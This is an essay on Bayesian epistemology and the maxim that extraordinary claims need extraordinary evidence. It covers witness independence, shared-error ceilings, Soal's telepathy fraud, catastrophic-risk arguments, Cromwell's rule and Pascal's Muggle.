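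The philosopher Paul Horwich generalized the idea in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). On his account, an improbable event is surprising only if it casts serious doubt on the assumptions that made it improbable. It can do this only if some rival assumption that isn't too far-fetched would have made the event likely.

There are about 8 × 10^67 ways to order a pack of 52 cards, so any particular order dealt from a well-shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10^68. A jumbled order doesn't surprise you, but if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you conclude that nobody shuffled them. Even if you had thought there was only one chance in a million of getting an unshuffled pack, that explanation is now more than 10^60 times as probable as luck.

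The jumbled order doesn't make it any more likely that somebody stacked the pack. If somebody had arranged the cards in exactly that order, that would explain the deal perfectly, but before the deal you had no more reason to suspect that order than any other. If the chance that somebody had stacked the pack was one in a million, you had to divide that chance among all 8 × 10^67 orders. The perfect fit multiplies that order's share by 8 × 10^67, which brings you back to one in a million. The philosopher William MacAskill calls results like the perfect order "fishy" and the rest "unlikely".

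George Schlesinger drew the same distinction with lottery winners. Nobody suspects a man who wins one draw with a billion tickets. If a woman wins three draws in a row, with a thousand tickets each, we want an investigation, although her result is exactly as improbable. Somebody had to win the big draw whether or not anyone cheated, but there was no guarantee that one person would win all three small ones. If the same thousand people enter each time, luck alone will produce a triple winner about once in a million such series. If there is a successful cheat in one series in ten thousand, a triple winner is about a hundred times more likely to be a cheat than to be lucky.

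McGrew applies this to testimony in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*. The philosopher Robert Fogelin had described a man called Henry, who keeps telling people about the celebrities he has met, and argued that the improbability of the meetings alone makes Henry unbelievable. McGrew replies that Henry is unbelievable because he tells several stories about events that would have had to happen independently, like a man who says he has won several lotteries.

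A calculation with hypothetical figures supports her. Suppose that one person in a thousand invents a celebrity encounter every week, and that everyone else has a real one about one week in a hundred and always mentions it. Henry's first story is about ten times more likely to be true than invented, because real encounters are more common than inventors. If he reports another the next week, the odds reverse, and he is ten times more likely to be an inventor. After a third, the odds that he is an inventor are a thousand to one. The second story therefore makes the *first* one less credible as well. But the low prior still matters. If a real encounter happened only one week in a hundred thousand, the odds would be a hundred to one against even Henry's first story.

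### A detailed story and the class it belongs to

Adding detail to a claim makes it less probable or leaves its probability unchanged, because "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. *Ticket 718,204 won* adds detail to *some ticket won*, which was almost certain in advance, whereas *a ghost in a grey dress stood on the third stair* adds detail to *there was a ghost*, which was not almost certain.

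Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* lists two things that can make a claim extraordinary: precise details that nothing yet supports, and a violation of a deep causal generalisation about how the world works. It excludes having important consequences and having few believers. When a witness supplies precise details, the report usually makes up for the improbability they add, because a mistaken or lying witness could have given many other details instead. If someone reports a ghost in a grey dress on the third stair, this applies to the dress and the stair but not to the ghost, since false ghost reports vary in their details but all include a ghost.

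It is therefore best to test the broad claim first, by asking how probable it was that any ghost would appear and how often people report ghosts when there are none. The dress is worth arguing about only if the broad claim passes this test. The lottery result is so easy to believe mostly because its broad claim needs no defence. Starting with the broad claim also helps avoid rejecting true stories, because a critic can make almost any true story look absurd by multiplying together the improbabilities of its details, as in Butler's presumption against Caesar.

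Details that no evidence supports, however, make a claim less probable. If the witness saw a grey dress, and you add that it was your grandmother coming to warn you about the stairs, the report does nothing to offset the improbability of what you added.

### Does the evidence itself have to be unusual?

A report in an ordinary newspaper has just overcome odds of a million to one. It is tempting to conclude that the maxim is false, and that ordinary evidence will do. There is, however, a sense in which the evidence has to be as rare as the claim, and the proof takes two lines. A claim H and a piece of evidence E cannot both be true more often than H is true, so

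P(H) ≥ P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E)

Dividing both sides by P(H | E) gives

**P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(H | E)**

The prior probability of the evidence can't exceed the claim's prior divided by its posterior. If evidence raises a claim from one in a million to 99%, the chance of getting that evidence was at most about one in 990,000. If such evidence turned up in one of every thousand similar cases, and the claim were true in 99% of the cases where it turned up, the claim would be true in at least about one case in a thousand, so its prior could not have been one in a million.

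LessWrong's *Extraordinary evidence* defines the term as evidence that makes an unlikely event likely. The inequality shows that such evidence must itself have been unlikely, so the maxim is a theorem under this definition.

The requirement that evidence be about as improbable as the claim it supports is much weaker than it seems. Before you opened the newspaper, the probability that it would name ticket 718,204 was exactly one in a million, so even a line of print was extraordinary enough. A biased newspaper that names that ticket in about one issue in a hundred does so far too often for its report to establish a one-in-a-million event. But any specific message is improbable in advance, because so many others could have taken its place. A telephone number scribbled on an envelope meets this requirement, and so does tomorrow's weather forecast if it is specific enough.

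The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Psychic Sam had only one chance in 9,999 of picking your number, but this did not make his advertisement good evidence, since he was just as likely to pick it if you were going to lose. For a posterior of p, the probability of getting the evidence *when the claim is false* must satisfy a stricter limit:

P(E and not-H) ≤ P(H) × (1 − p) / p

In the lottery, this comes to about one in 99 million. The honest newspaper falsely names your ticket one time in 100 million, so it narrowly passes, while Sam's advertisement fails by a wide margin.

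### Is the maxim false or trivial?

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig (2018), in *Do Extraordinary Events Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, thinks that sceptics have misused Bayes' theorem. He believed a news report that a particular person in South Carolina had won a lottery jackpot of over a billion dollars, at odds of about one in 320 million. He says the evidence did not have to be "enormous or unusual at all but just more probable" if the person had won than if they had not. He accuses sceptics of switching between two meanings of "extraordinary". In his view, the maxim is false if the word means enormous or unusual, and "trivially true", in Lydia McGrew's phrase, if it means only that the evidence favours the claim.

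Craig is right that believing the news takes neither a special kind of evidence nor a great deal of it. But "just more probable" is far too weak, as he recognises earlier in the same answer by saying "much more probable". For the win to be more likely than not, the report has to be more than 320 million times as probable if that person won as it is if they didn't. The evening news can meet this standard because a mistaken newsreader could name anyone else in the country. Suppose instead that a colleague tells you that *she* has won the jackpot. If one ticket-holder in a million would say this falsely, whether as a joke or after misreading the ticket, the likelihood ratio is at most a million. The odds are then still about 320 to 1 against her, so you would be right to want to see the ticket.

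The lottery example therefore gives little support to miracle claims, Craig's real subject. It shows that a little testimony can overcome enormous odds if false reports of that particular event are rarer still. Craig and Hume disagree about whether false reports of resurrections are that rare. The charge of triviality is fairer, but neither it nor Earman's similar charge against Hume makes the warning useless.

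Deming attacks the maxim on different grounds. He takes a rule from Hume for how many observations an extraordinary claim needs. If people have watched lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead will stay up when you let go of it.

Campbell's ferry is a problem for this rule too, since Deming would presumably need two thousand and one witnesses to the sinking, when one is usually enough. After two thousand safe crossings, the rule of succession gives the next crossing about one chance in two thousand of ending badly, so a single stranger's report can make the sinking more likely than not if fewer than one stranger in two thousand would invent such a story. Campbell then supposes he learns that the stranger is a notorious liar who enjoys alarming people, and he is right to stop believing the report. Deming's rule can't explain this, because the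 number of reports hasn't changed. The odds form can, because a notorious liar is much more likely than an ordinary stranger to report a sinking when the boat is safe.

Deming is more persuasive about what counts as evidence against a claim. He points out that millions of falling stones do not make it extraordinary to say that somebody has built a flying machine, because stones have no engines or wings. Novelty alone is not evidence against a claim, and scientists who quote the maxim against an awkward result sometimes forget this. But Deming goes too far with cold fusion. If an experimenter claims to have produced heat, and has changed even one parameter from a thousand earlier failures, he says that the score is no longer a thousand to one against but "one-to-zero in favor". This would make every failure irrelevant to any trial that differed from it at all, and every trial differs from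 earlier ones somehow. Similar failures should still count, and how much depends on whether there is reason to think the change matters.

### When the claim is its own evidence

The economist Robin Hanson reversed the maxim in a 2007 blog post called *Extraordinary Claims ARE Extraordinary Evidence*. He argued that people rarely say strange and specific things without a good reason, so making such a claim is already strong evidence for it. This is true of the lottery, where the newspaper's report is the only evidence you have and multiplies the odds that the reported number won by 99 million.

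Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, replied in *Some Claims Are Just Too Extraordinary* that he would not believe someone who said their coffee was violating conservation of angular momentum. He might believe the same report in a physics journal after at least three replications, because journals and replication exist to keep false claims out. Hanson answered that the basic problem is that some people are too gullible about some types of extreme claim, not that some hypotheses are too extraordinary.

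Yudkowsky emphasises the prior and Hanson emphasises how often people make such claims falsely, but both numbers matter. Yudkowsky and Hanson would get the same answer if an event a thousand times rarer always had a thousand times fewer false reports. This happens in a lottery, because with more tickets, a mistaken report is less likely to name any particular one. Few people have ever falsely claimed that their coffee broke the laws of physics, so Hanson is right that such a claim would be remarkable. But people do joke, hallucinate and misunderstand what they see, and none of this becomes much rarer when the law in question is better established, so the prior can keep falling long after the rate of false claims has levelled off.

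Hanson tested his view in a mathematical model, *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*. A forecaster receives a noisy signal about the size of the next disaster and makes a public prediction. Larger disasters are rarer, with their frequency falling as a power of their size. The forecaster wants to be accurate but sometimes makes mistakes, and also wants the attention that bigger predictions get. A listener who knows all this should scale the prediction down, both because the forecaster wants attention and because large disasters are rare. Their rarity matters more when the forecaster is more error-prone.

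In this model, neither correction depends on the size of the predicted disaster. If you should divide a prediction of a thousand deaths by ten, you should also divide a prediction of ten million by ten. The more extreme claim needs no extra suspicion, which supports Hanson's side. But this result depends on the type of error he assumes. His forecaster's predictions scatter around the truth in a bell curve, so wild exaggerations almost never occur. If one forecaster in a thousand made numbers up, most of the largest predictions would come from such forecasters, and the right discount would grow with the size of the claim. Hanson agreed that other models might give different results, and said he had not yet shown that attention-seeking is the larger effect in practice.

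Mark Xu's *Strong Evidence Is Common* makes a related point using his own name. Before he introduces himself, the odds that a stranger has that name are perhaps one to a million. Afterwards, he guesses, most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". Hearing him say his name therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, roughly the evidence that 24 heads in a row give for a two-headed coin. Reading on Wikipedia that a city is a country's capital gives similarly strong evidence. Xu concludes that extraordinary evidence may be more common than people think, and that they should be less timid about reaching extreme probabilities.

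Xu's best examples all work like lotteries. There are many names, and someone giving a false one could pick any of them. A commenter remarks that he would have been much more suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, because a joker might well choose the name of a famous prime minister of Singapore.

Xu's other example is less convincing. He says that you need evidence of only 200 to 1 (99 to 1 would be enough) to be 50% sure that you are among the top 1% of stock-market traders, and that this might be easy to get. But while a false lottery report could name any of a million numbers, everybody who is wrong about being a top trader believes the same flattering thing, and many of them have evidence for it through luck. If one ordinary trader in twenty has a year as good as yours by chance, that year gives you a likelihood ratio of at most 20. Satvik Beri, a data scientist who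 commented on the post, said that studies of hedge funds find almost no relation between a manager's results over five years and the results the year after.

*Weak Evidence Is Common* points out that strong evidence can appear many times a day and still be a tiny fraction of all the evidence you receive. The same observation can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. If somebody asks whether you are evil and you say "no", your answer is strong evidence that you speak English but weak evidence about your character. Ronny Fernandez objected that truly extraordinary claims usually start far below one in a million. If a claim starts at one in a trillion, evidence as strong as Xu's introduction raises it only to one in 50,000.

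In the most useful reply, Marcello Herreshoff argues that huge likelihood ratios are common when they make an obscure hypothesis worth considering, but much rarer when they make a plausible hypothesis nearly certain. Two words can raise the probability that a man is called Mark Xu from one in a million to 95%. Raising it from there to 99.9999% is harder, because the remaining doubt is concentrated in a few explanations that predict the same evidence. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, no number of licences will make you more than 99.9% sure of anybody's name.

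## Why does piling up evidence sometimes stop helping?

Extra driving licences cannot rule out an identity thief, but people often expect extra witnesses to rule out almost anything. In 1699 an anonymous essay in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society gave a formula for how confidence grows with the number of witnesses. If one reporter makes you 50% sure that a ship has come in, two make you 75% sure and three 87.5%, because each removes half of the remaining doubt. Earman points out that similar reasoning supports the opposite result, in which three reporters leave you only 12.5% sure. The essay's formula ignores both the prior probability that the ship has arrived and how often people report ships that have not.

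The odds form of Bayes' theorem multiplies a claim's prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If n witnesses make their mistakes independently, and each report has a likelihood ratio of r, their joint likelihood ratio is r^n. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, used this against Hume in 1838. Suppose a trillion people have died and stayed dead, so that by the rule of succession the next death has about one chance in a trillion of ending in a resurrection. If each witness tells ten truths for every falsehood, each report multiplies the odds by 10, and thirteen witnesses bring them to about 10 to 1 in favour. Babbage set a stricter test, which took twenty-five witnesses to meet because the chance that they were wrong had to end up smaller than the resurrection's prior probability.

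Earman shows that the witnesses need not be truthful most of the time. Suppose each would report a miracle 66% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, but 218 of these witnesses can overcome odds of a billion to one against the miracle. Holder (1998) likewise argues in *Hume on miracles* that many testimonies, each too weak alone, can together make a miracle highly probable. But the quality of the witnesses must not fall too quickly. If the first has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each later one has the square root of the ratio before it, even infinitely many will never multiply the odds by more than 4.

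Babbage considered only two possibilities, that the event happened or that every witness independently got it wrong, "collusion being, by hypothesis, out of the question". He said that nobody had yet collected the facts needed to treat collusion mathematically, but a rough treatment needs only one more number.

### A limit that more witnesses cannot raise

Let c be the chance that, if the claim is false, a single common error makes every witness report it anyway. The error might be a conspiracy, an optical illusion or a rumour that they all heard. If the claim is false, the probability of getting all the testimony is then at least c, however many witnesses there are. If the claim is true, that probability is at most 1. Therefore

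**likelihood ratio ≤ 1/c**

More evidence can stop helping when a possible shared error puts a *ceiling on the likelihood ratio*. Suppose a claim has prior odds of one to a billion, and ten witnesses each give a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 in its favour. If their errors are independent, the joint likelihood ratio is ten billion, and the posterior odds are 10 to 1 in favour. But if there is one chance in ten thousand of a shared error that would produce all ten reports even if the claim were false, the joint ratio cannot exceed 10,000, and the posterior odds cannot exceed one to a hundred thousand.

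The table assumes that every witness would report a real event, and that without a common error each has a 10% chance of reporting one that didn't happen.

| Witnesses | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, c = 1 in 10,000 | Posterior odds, c = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 to 100 million |
| 2 | 100 | 99 | 1 to 10 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 to 200,000 |
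| 6 | 1 million | 9,901 | 1 to 101,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | just under 10,000 | 1 to 100,000 |

Counting cases gives the same answer. In a billion such cases, the claim is true about once, and a single error misleads all ten witnesses about 100,000 times. Ten separate mistakes coincide too rarely to affect the result much. So when all ten witnesses agree, the cause is almost certainly a shared error.

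For the claim to become more probable than not, c must be smaller than the prior odds. This is Millican's corrected version of Hume's maxim, applied to all the witnesses at once. It helps explain why Hume would have accepted the eight days of darkness but not Queen Elizabeth's resurrection. It is hard to think of one mistake or plot that could affect every nation's records, but a single plot could explain the whole court's testimony. Hume attributed such testimony to "the knavery and folly of men". If a plot is more probable than a resurrection, he was right that more courtiers would make no difference, but he still had to show that a plot is more probable.

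### Witnesses in sealed cells

Shared errors are hard to rule out because witnesses influence each other. If one bystander says that a robber wore a clown mask, another who barely saw him may start to remember a mask too. There may also be fewer reports than there seem to be. Paul told the Corinthians that 500 people had seen the risen Jesus, but as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) points out, this is one report of 500 witnesses, not 500 reports. A single mistake by Paul or his source would account for all 500 supposed witnesses.

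Earman thinks that someone could in principle arrange for witnesses to be independent. He admits that keeping them apart might not be enough for reports of alien abduction, since human brains could be "hard wired" to produce such experiences. Millican wonders whether we are supposed to set up a rigorous experiment and then wait for a miracle. He adds that independent witnesses will not persuade you unless you *know* they are independent. Any doubt you have about this is part of c.

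The philosopher Arif Ahmed imagines such an experiment in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), his reply to Babbage and Earman. He reverses the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every cell. In Ahmed's version, people in sealed cells all watch one stage, where a prophet has announced a miracle. They are honest, sensible and sceptical, and have never been in contact with each other. Each writes down what they saw and leaves. They all report that a man weighing about 150 pounds walked across a tank of water with nothing to hold him up.

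No witness has influenced another, but Ahmed argues that the reports lack the independence that Babbage's calculation requires. The calculation assumes that if you knew there had been no miracle, one false report would not lead you to expect another. Suppose you are the man on the water and know it was a trick. You learn from the first report that the trick was good enough to fool somebody, so you become more confident that it fooled the next person too.

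Suppose you give the miracle a prior of one in a million, and a trick good enough to fool everybody a prior of one in a thousand. You would expect all the reports to agree in either case, so each report multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Once there are enough reports to rule out everything else, the probability of a trick is 99.9% and that of a miracle is 0.1%. Both are about a thousand times more probable than they were, but the trick is still a thousand times more probable than the miracle.

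Babbage's theorem still holds whenever its conditions are met. Ahmed's conclusion also depends on which explanation you favoured beforehand. Anyone who initially thought a miracle more likely than a perfect trick would end up believing in the miracle. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Ahmed answers that even religious people should begin by doubting any particular miracle, because the world's religions report so many and each believer accepts only a few.

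### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 hits

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analyses a real example from telepathy research in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, asked Gloria Stewart to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Chance alone would give about 7,420 hits in 37,100 guesses, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical size of a random fluctuation) of 77. She scored 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

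The likelihood ratio favouring a telepathic ability that gives exactly her success rate of 25.4% over pure guessing is about 10^136. (The common shortcut of approximating the exact distribution with a bell curve would have overstated this ratio by a factor of more than a hundred million.) Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at about one in ten billion, so on this calculation the evidence should have been far more than enough to convince him. Yet he wrote that this kind of experiment could never convince him.

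Jaynes's reason was that there are other possibilities besides guessing and telepathy. Somebody might have kept careless records, left out Mrs Stewart's bad days or invented the data. Mrs Stewart might have been playing a trick with a small mirror. He thought perhaps a hundred such explanations were worth considering, and called them all "deception", whether intended or not. Each could produce her score about as easily as telepathy could, and he considered each more probable than telepathy to begin with.

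Suppose that all forms of deception together have a prior, c, of 1%. The data rule out pure guessing but leave the ratio of deception to telepathy unchanged at a hundred million to one. Deception rises from 1% to near certainty, while telepathy rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred million. Evidence that seemed to support telepathy by a factor of 10^136 has raised its probability by a factor of only 100, the maximum possible when c is 1%. The exact score doesn't favor telepathy over deception, because nobody had predicted 25.4% under either hypothesis.

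Jaynes says that such evidence has "the opposite effect on our state of belief" from the one its advocates want. This is slightly too strong, since on his own formula the data do make telepathy more probable, though they raise the probability of deception far more. He also recognised the uncomfortable consequence that listeners who reason perfectly well can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. They would have disbelieved a genuine telepath in this experiment for the same reason.

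Mrs Stewart's results turned out to be fraudulent. *Samuel George Soal*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, describes how the fraud was uncovered. In 1978 Betty Markwick examined the target numbers Soal had used with another subject, Basil Shackleton, and found that long runs of digits were repeated. Some of the repeats contained an extra digit, which almost always matched Shackleton's guess. Markwick and Donald West later studied the records of the Stewart tests and reported in 2018 that most of the score sheets were modified copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. On the originals, some of the digits that had scored hits differed from the rest in ink or alignment. The entry describes Mrs Stewart as a victim of Soal's manipulation.

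Soal had helpers and witnesses, but he could tamper with the records of every session. Another hundred thousand guesses would have strengthened the case against chance without making cheating less likely. More data can also fail to rule out honest errors. A timing fault affected all the neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light in 2011, and when the psychologist Daryl Bem published evidence of precognition that year, many of his colleagues suspected the methods they used themselves.

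### When the argument might be wrong

A calculation can also go wrong as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

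Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is a thousand times higher than the report's figure of one in a billion. The chance of error again limits how strong the evidence can be. If one argument in a thousand would be reassuring by mistake, a reassuring argument can lower the odds of catastrophe by a factor of a thousand at most, in this case from one in a thousand to one in a million.

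A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes when lives are at stake. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

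Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, for instance by producing "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the stars. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mistake at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

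The collider's safety case had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even in a universe where planets are often destroyed, any observers would find themselves on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This was lower than the original estimate, so it supported the safety case's conclusion despite the flaw.

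Extremely small probability estimates are the most vulnerable to flaws in the arguments behind them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on catastrophic risks. If only one such argument in a trillion is flawed, and only one flawed argument in a trillion conceals a disaster, the probability of disaster is 10^−24, ten thousand trillion times his figure.

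Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is one in a billion, a flaw is more likely to hide a higher risk than a lower one, because almost any other value is higher. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They accept that their own paper could be wrong, but say this changes little. If there is a 90% chance that you should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined probability is still about one in ten million.

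The weak point is P(X | not-A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider, yet think it would be "overly bold" to put it below 0.15% without a further argument. Someone who already thought it absurd that a collider could destroy the Earth would put it far lower. The formula shows that you can't just adopt the report's figure, but the number you should use instead depends on what you would have believed without the report.

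### Raising the ceiling

The best way to raise the ceiling is to find evidence that the same error could not have produced. If two methods each have a one in ten thousand chance of failing as a whole, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred million. The ceiling rises from ten thousand to a hundred million, whereas doubling the number of witnesses to the original event would not have raised it. A third such method would raise it to a trillion, enough to overcome prior odds of one to a billion.

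In Ahmed's experiment, people who had built the stage or watched from beneath the tank could help rule out a trick, but another thousand people in the cells could not. Similarly, if a murder suspect has an innocent explanation for leaving DNA at the scene, ten more laboratories confirming that the DNA is his wouldn't strengthen the case against him.

Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining several arguments in this way. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If both arguments failed, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still show that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. The three arguments are not completely independent,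 because they all rely on current physics. Any errors they share still limit how much confidence they can provide together, though that limit is higher than for a single argument.

Having opponents check the work helps guard against deception. Soal instead replaced an earlier colleague with a former student, saying he preferred "an atmosphere free from suspicion". The only other experimenter who tested Mrs Stewart found nothing beyond chance, although by then she had reportedly lost her powers.

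Jaynes had faced this kind of disbelief himself. He and his student Larry Bretthorst developed a method for analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. In *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, he says that people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement, but their colleagues thought it more likely that they were charlatans. They won acceptance by giving away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves.

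Finding and removing an error also raises the ceiling, if that error accounted for much of c. But the discovery is also evidence about how many errors remain. Learning that a safety case went uncorrected for five years should make you more confident about the step that has now been fixed, and perhaps less confident about the others. Long use can also be a weak test. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in the standard Java libraries that programmers used for nine years before anyone noticed a bug. The bug appeared only in very large lists, so successful searches of shorter ones were no evidence against it.

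## Can a prior be too low for any evidence to overturn?

Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at one in ten billion, which good enough evidence could have overcome, even though Mrs Stewart's guesses could not. If he had put it at zero, the quality of the evidence would have made no difference. The proof is short. A claim H and a piece of evidence E cannot both be true more often than H is true, so if P(H) is 0, P(H and E) is 0 too, and

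P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0

This posterior is the prior for the next piece of evidence, so the probability of H stays at zero however much evidence arrives. A credence of 1 in H likewise stays at 1, because the denial of H then has a credence of zero.

The proof assumes that P(E) is above zero. Suppose you are certain that every coin in the bag is fair, and somebody turns one over and shows you a second head. If you had also ruled out any trick or mistake, you gave this observation a probability of zero, so Bayes' theorem divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined.

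### Cromwell's rule

The laws of probability allow a prior of zero. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1980) thought it "unreasonably rigid" to keep such a prior whatever the evidence. He proposed an extra requirement that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have a prior of zero. Data can then eventually make the true value almost certain, whichever it is.

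Lindley named Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 asking its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* gives the usual form of the rule, which is never to give probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone cannot settle. Lindley's best-known example is the moon being made of green cheese. He advised giving that a probability of perhaps one in a million, because if you gave it zero, even samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts would not change your mind.

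The exemption for logic is debatable. Lindley says the rule does not apply to the millionth digit of π, because a long and accurate calculation can establish it. But people make mistakes in long calculations, and Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that some would extend the rule to logical facts. Anyone who does so also has to change the standard laws of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1.

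Few people say outright that they give something a probability of zero, but it is easier to do so by accident when choosing a model. Lindley imagines a scientist who assumes that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still thinks the next digit has a 1/2 probability of being a one, because the model gives a biased coin zero probability. Allowing any degree of bias solves that problem, but the scientist will still learn nothing from perfect alternation between 0 and 1, since half the digits are ones and their order doesn't matter in the model. A model in which each digit can depend on the one before it can capture the alternation but will miss some longer pattern.

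Lindley advises using a simple model while it fits, keeping your credence in it a little below 1, and being ready to abandon it. *The Spirit of Cromwell’s Rule* similarly argues that when Bayesian reasoning seems to give absurd results, the cause is the simplified models that textbooks teach, which break down in extreme cases, and not the Bayesian formalism.

### When there are infinitely many possibilities

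Philosophers use the term *regularity* for the requirement that every possibility have a positive probability. Part of its appeal is Lindley's point about learning, and another part concerns betting. If you give a possible event a probability of zero, you should be willing to promise somebody a million pounds if it happens and ask for nothing in return. It seems foolish to consider this bet fair, since you could lose but never win.

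Regularity is hard to keep when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose a dart lands at a random point on a line. At most two points can each have a probability of 1/2 or more, because the total cannot exceed 1. In general, at most n points can each have a probability of 1/n or more. You could therefore list all the points with positive probability, though the list might be endless. Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, can include every point on a line. Nearly all the points must therefore have probability zero, even though the dart could land on any of them.

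Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, proposed giving such points *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson argued against this in 2007 with the example of a coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has a probability of 1/2, and heads on all the later tosses. The later tosses also form an endless series, so the probability that they all land heads should be x again. Then x = x/2, and the only solution is zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

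Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers reject the step that assigns the same probability, x, to both series. In their theory, the series that starts with the second toss has one toss fewer, so it is twice as likely to be all heads. This is consistent, but it means two endless series of fair tosses can have different chances of being all heads just because one started earlier.

The philosopher Alan Hájek objects more generally that however many infinitesimals the defenders of regularity add to the numbers available as probabilities, somebody can describe a set of possibilities too large for them. Thomas Hofweber replies that the defenders can choose a new number system to suit each set, and don't need one that works for all of them. That seems to me a fair answer to the charge that regularity is impossible, though it makes the requirement much more complicated than it first looked.

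Infinitesimals would not give Lindley what he wanted in any case. An infinitesimal prior multiplied by any ordinary likelihood ratio is still infinitesimal, so, as with a prior of zero, no evidence of finite strength can make the claim probable. For continuous quantities, Lindley required a positive probability for every interval, however narrow, rather than for every single point. This is enough for measurement, because instruments report values only to within some margin, but not for exact laws, because Bayes's prior meets the requirement and still gives every exceptionless law a probability of zero.

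### Counting a tiny prior in doublings

A tiny but positive prior is much easier to overcome than it looks. Each head from the bag of coins doubled the odds, and statisticians call that much evidence one *bit*. A prior of one in 2^k therefore needs k bits to reach roughly even odds. Since 10^30 is about 2^100, a claim with a prior of one in 10^30 needs about 100 bits.

| Prior | Doublings needed for even odds |
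|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 |
| One in a million (the two-headed coin) | 20 |
| One in ten billion (Jaynes on telepathy) | 34 |
| One in 10^30 | 100 |
| One in 10^80 (roughly, one particular atom in the observable universe) | 266 |

If a bag held 10^30 coins, all fair except one with two heads, and you drew a coin and tossed a hundred heads in a row, there would be a 56% chance that you had drawn the two-headed one. The tosses would take only a few minutes. Arbital points out that probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away on a log-odds scale, so no finite amount of evidence can take you to either from a probability in between.

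### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment about a prior so low that it is effectively zero. A stranger asks you for five dollars. He says that our universe is a simulation, that he has powers outside it, and that in return he will save a googolplex lives. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) Even if you don't believe him, the number of lives multiplied by your credence that he is telling the truth is enormous unless that credence is as low as about one in a googolplex. Penalising claims for their complexity is not enough to make it that low, because it takes only a few words to describe a googolplex.

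Robin Hanson suggested that the prior probability of having a unique influence over N people should be proportional to 1/N, which Yudkowsky calls a *leverage penalty*. If a googolplex people exist, hardly any of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest, so the prior probability that you are one of those few should be about one in a googolplex.

The stranger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start to scream. You still refuse to believe that he can save a googolplex lives. You would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. If your senses delivered a million bits a second for a century, and every bit favoured his claim, you would have only about 3 × 10^15. The chance that your brain is malfunctioning is also far greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this Pascal's Muggle, after Pascal's wager and the people without magic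 in the Harry Potter books.

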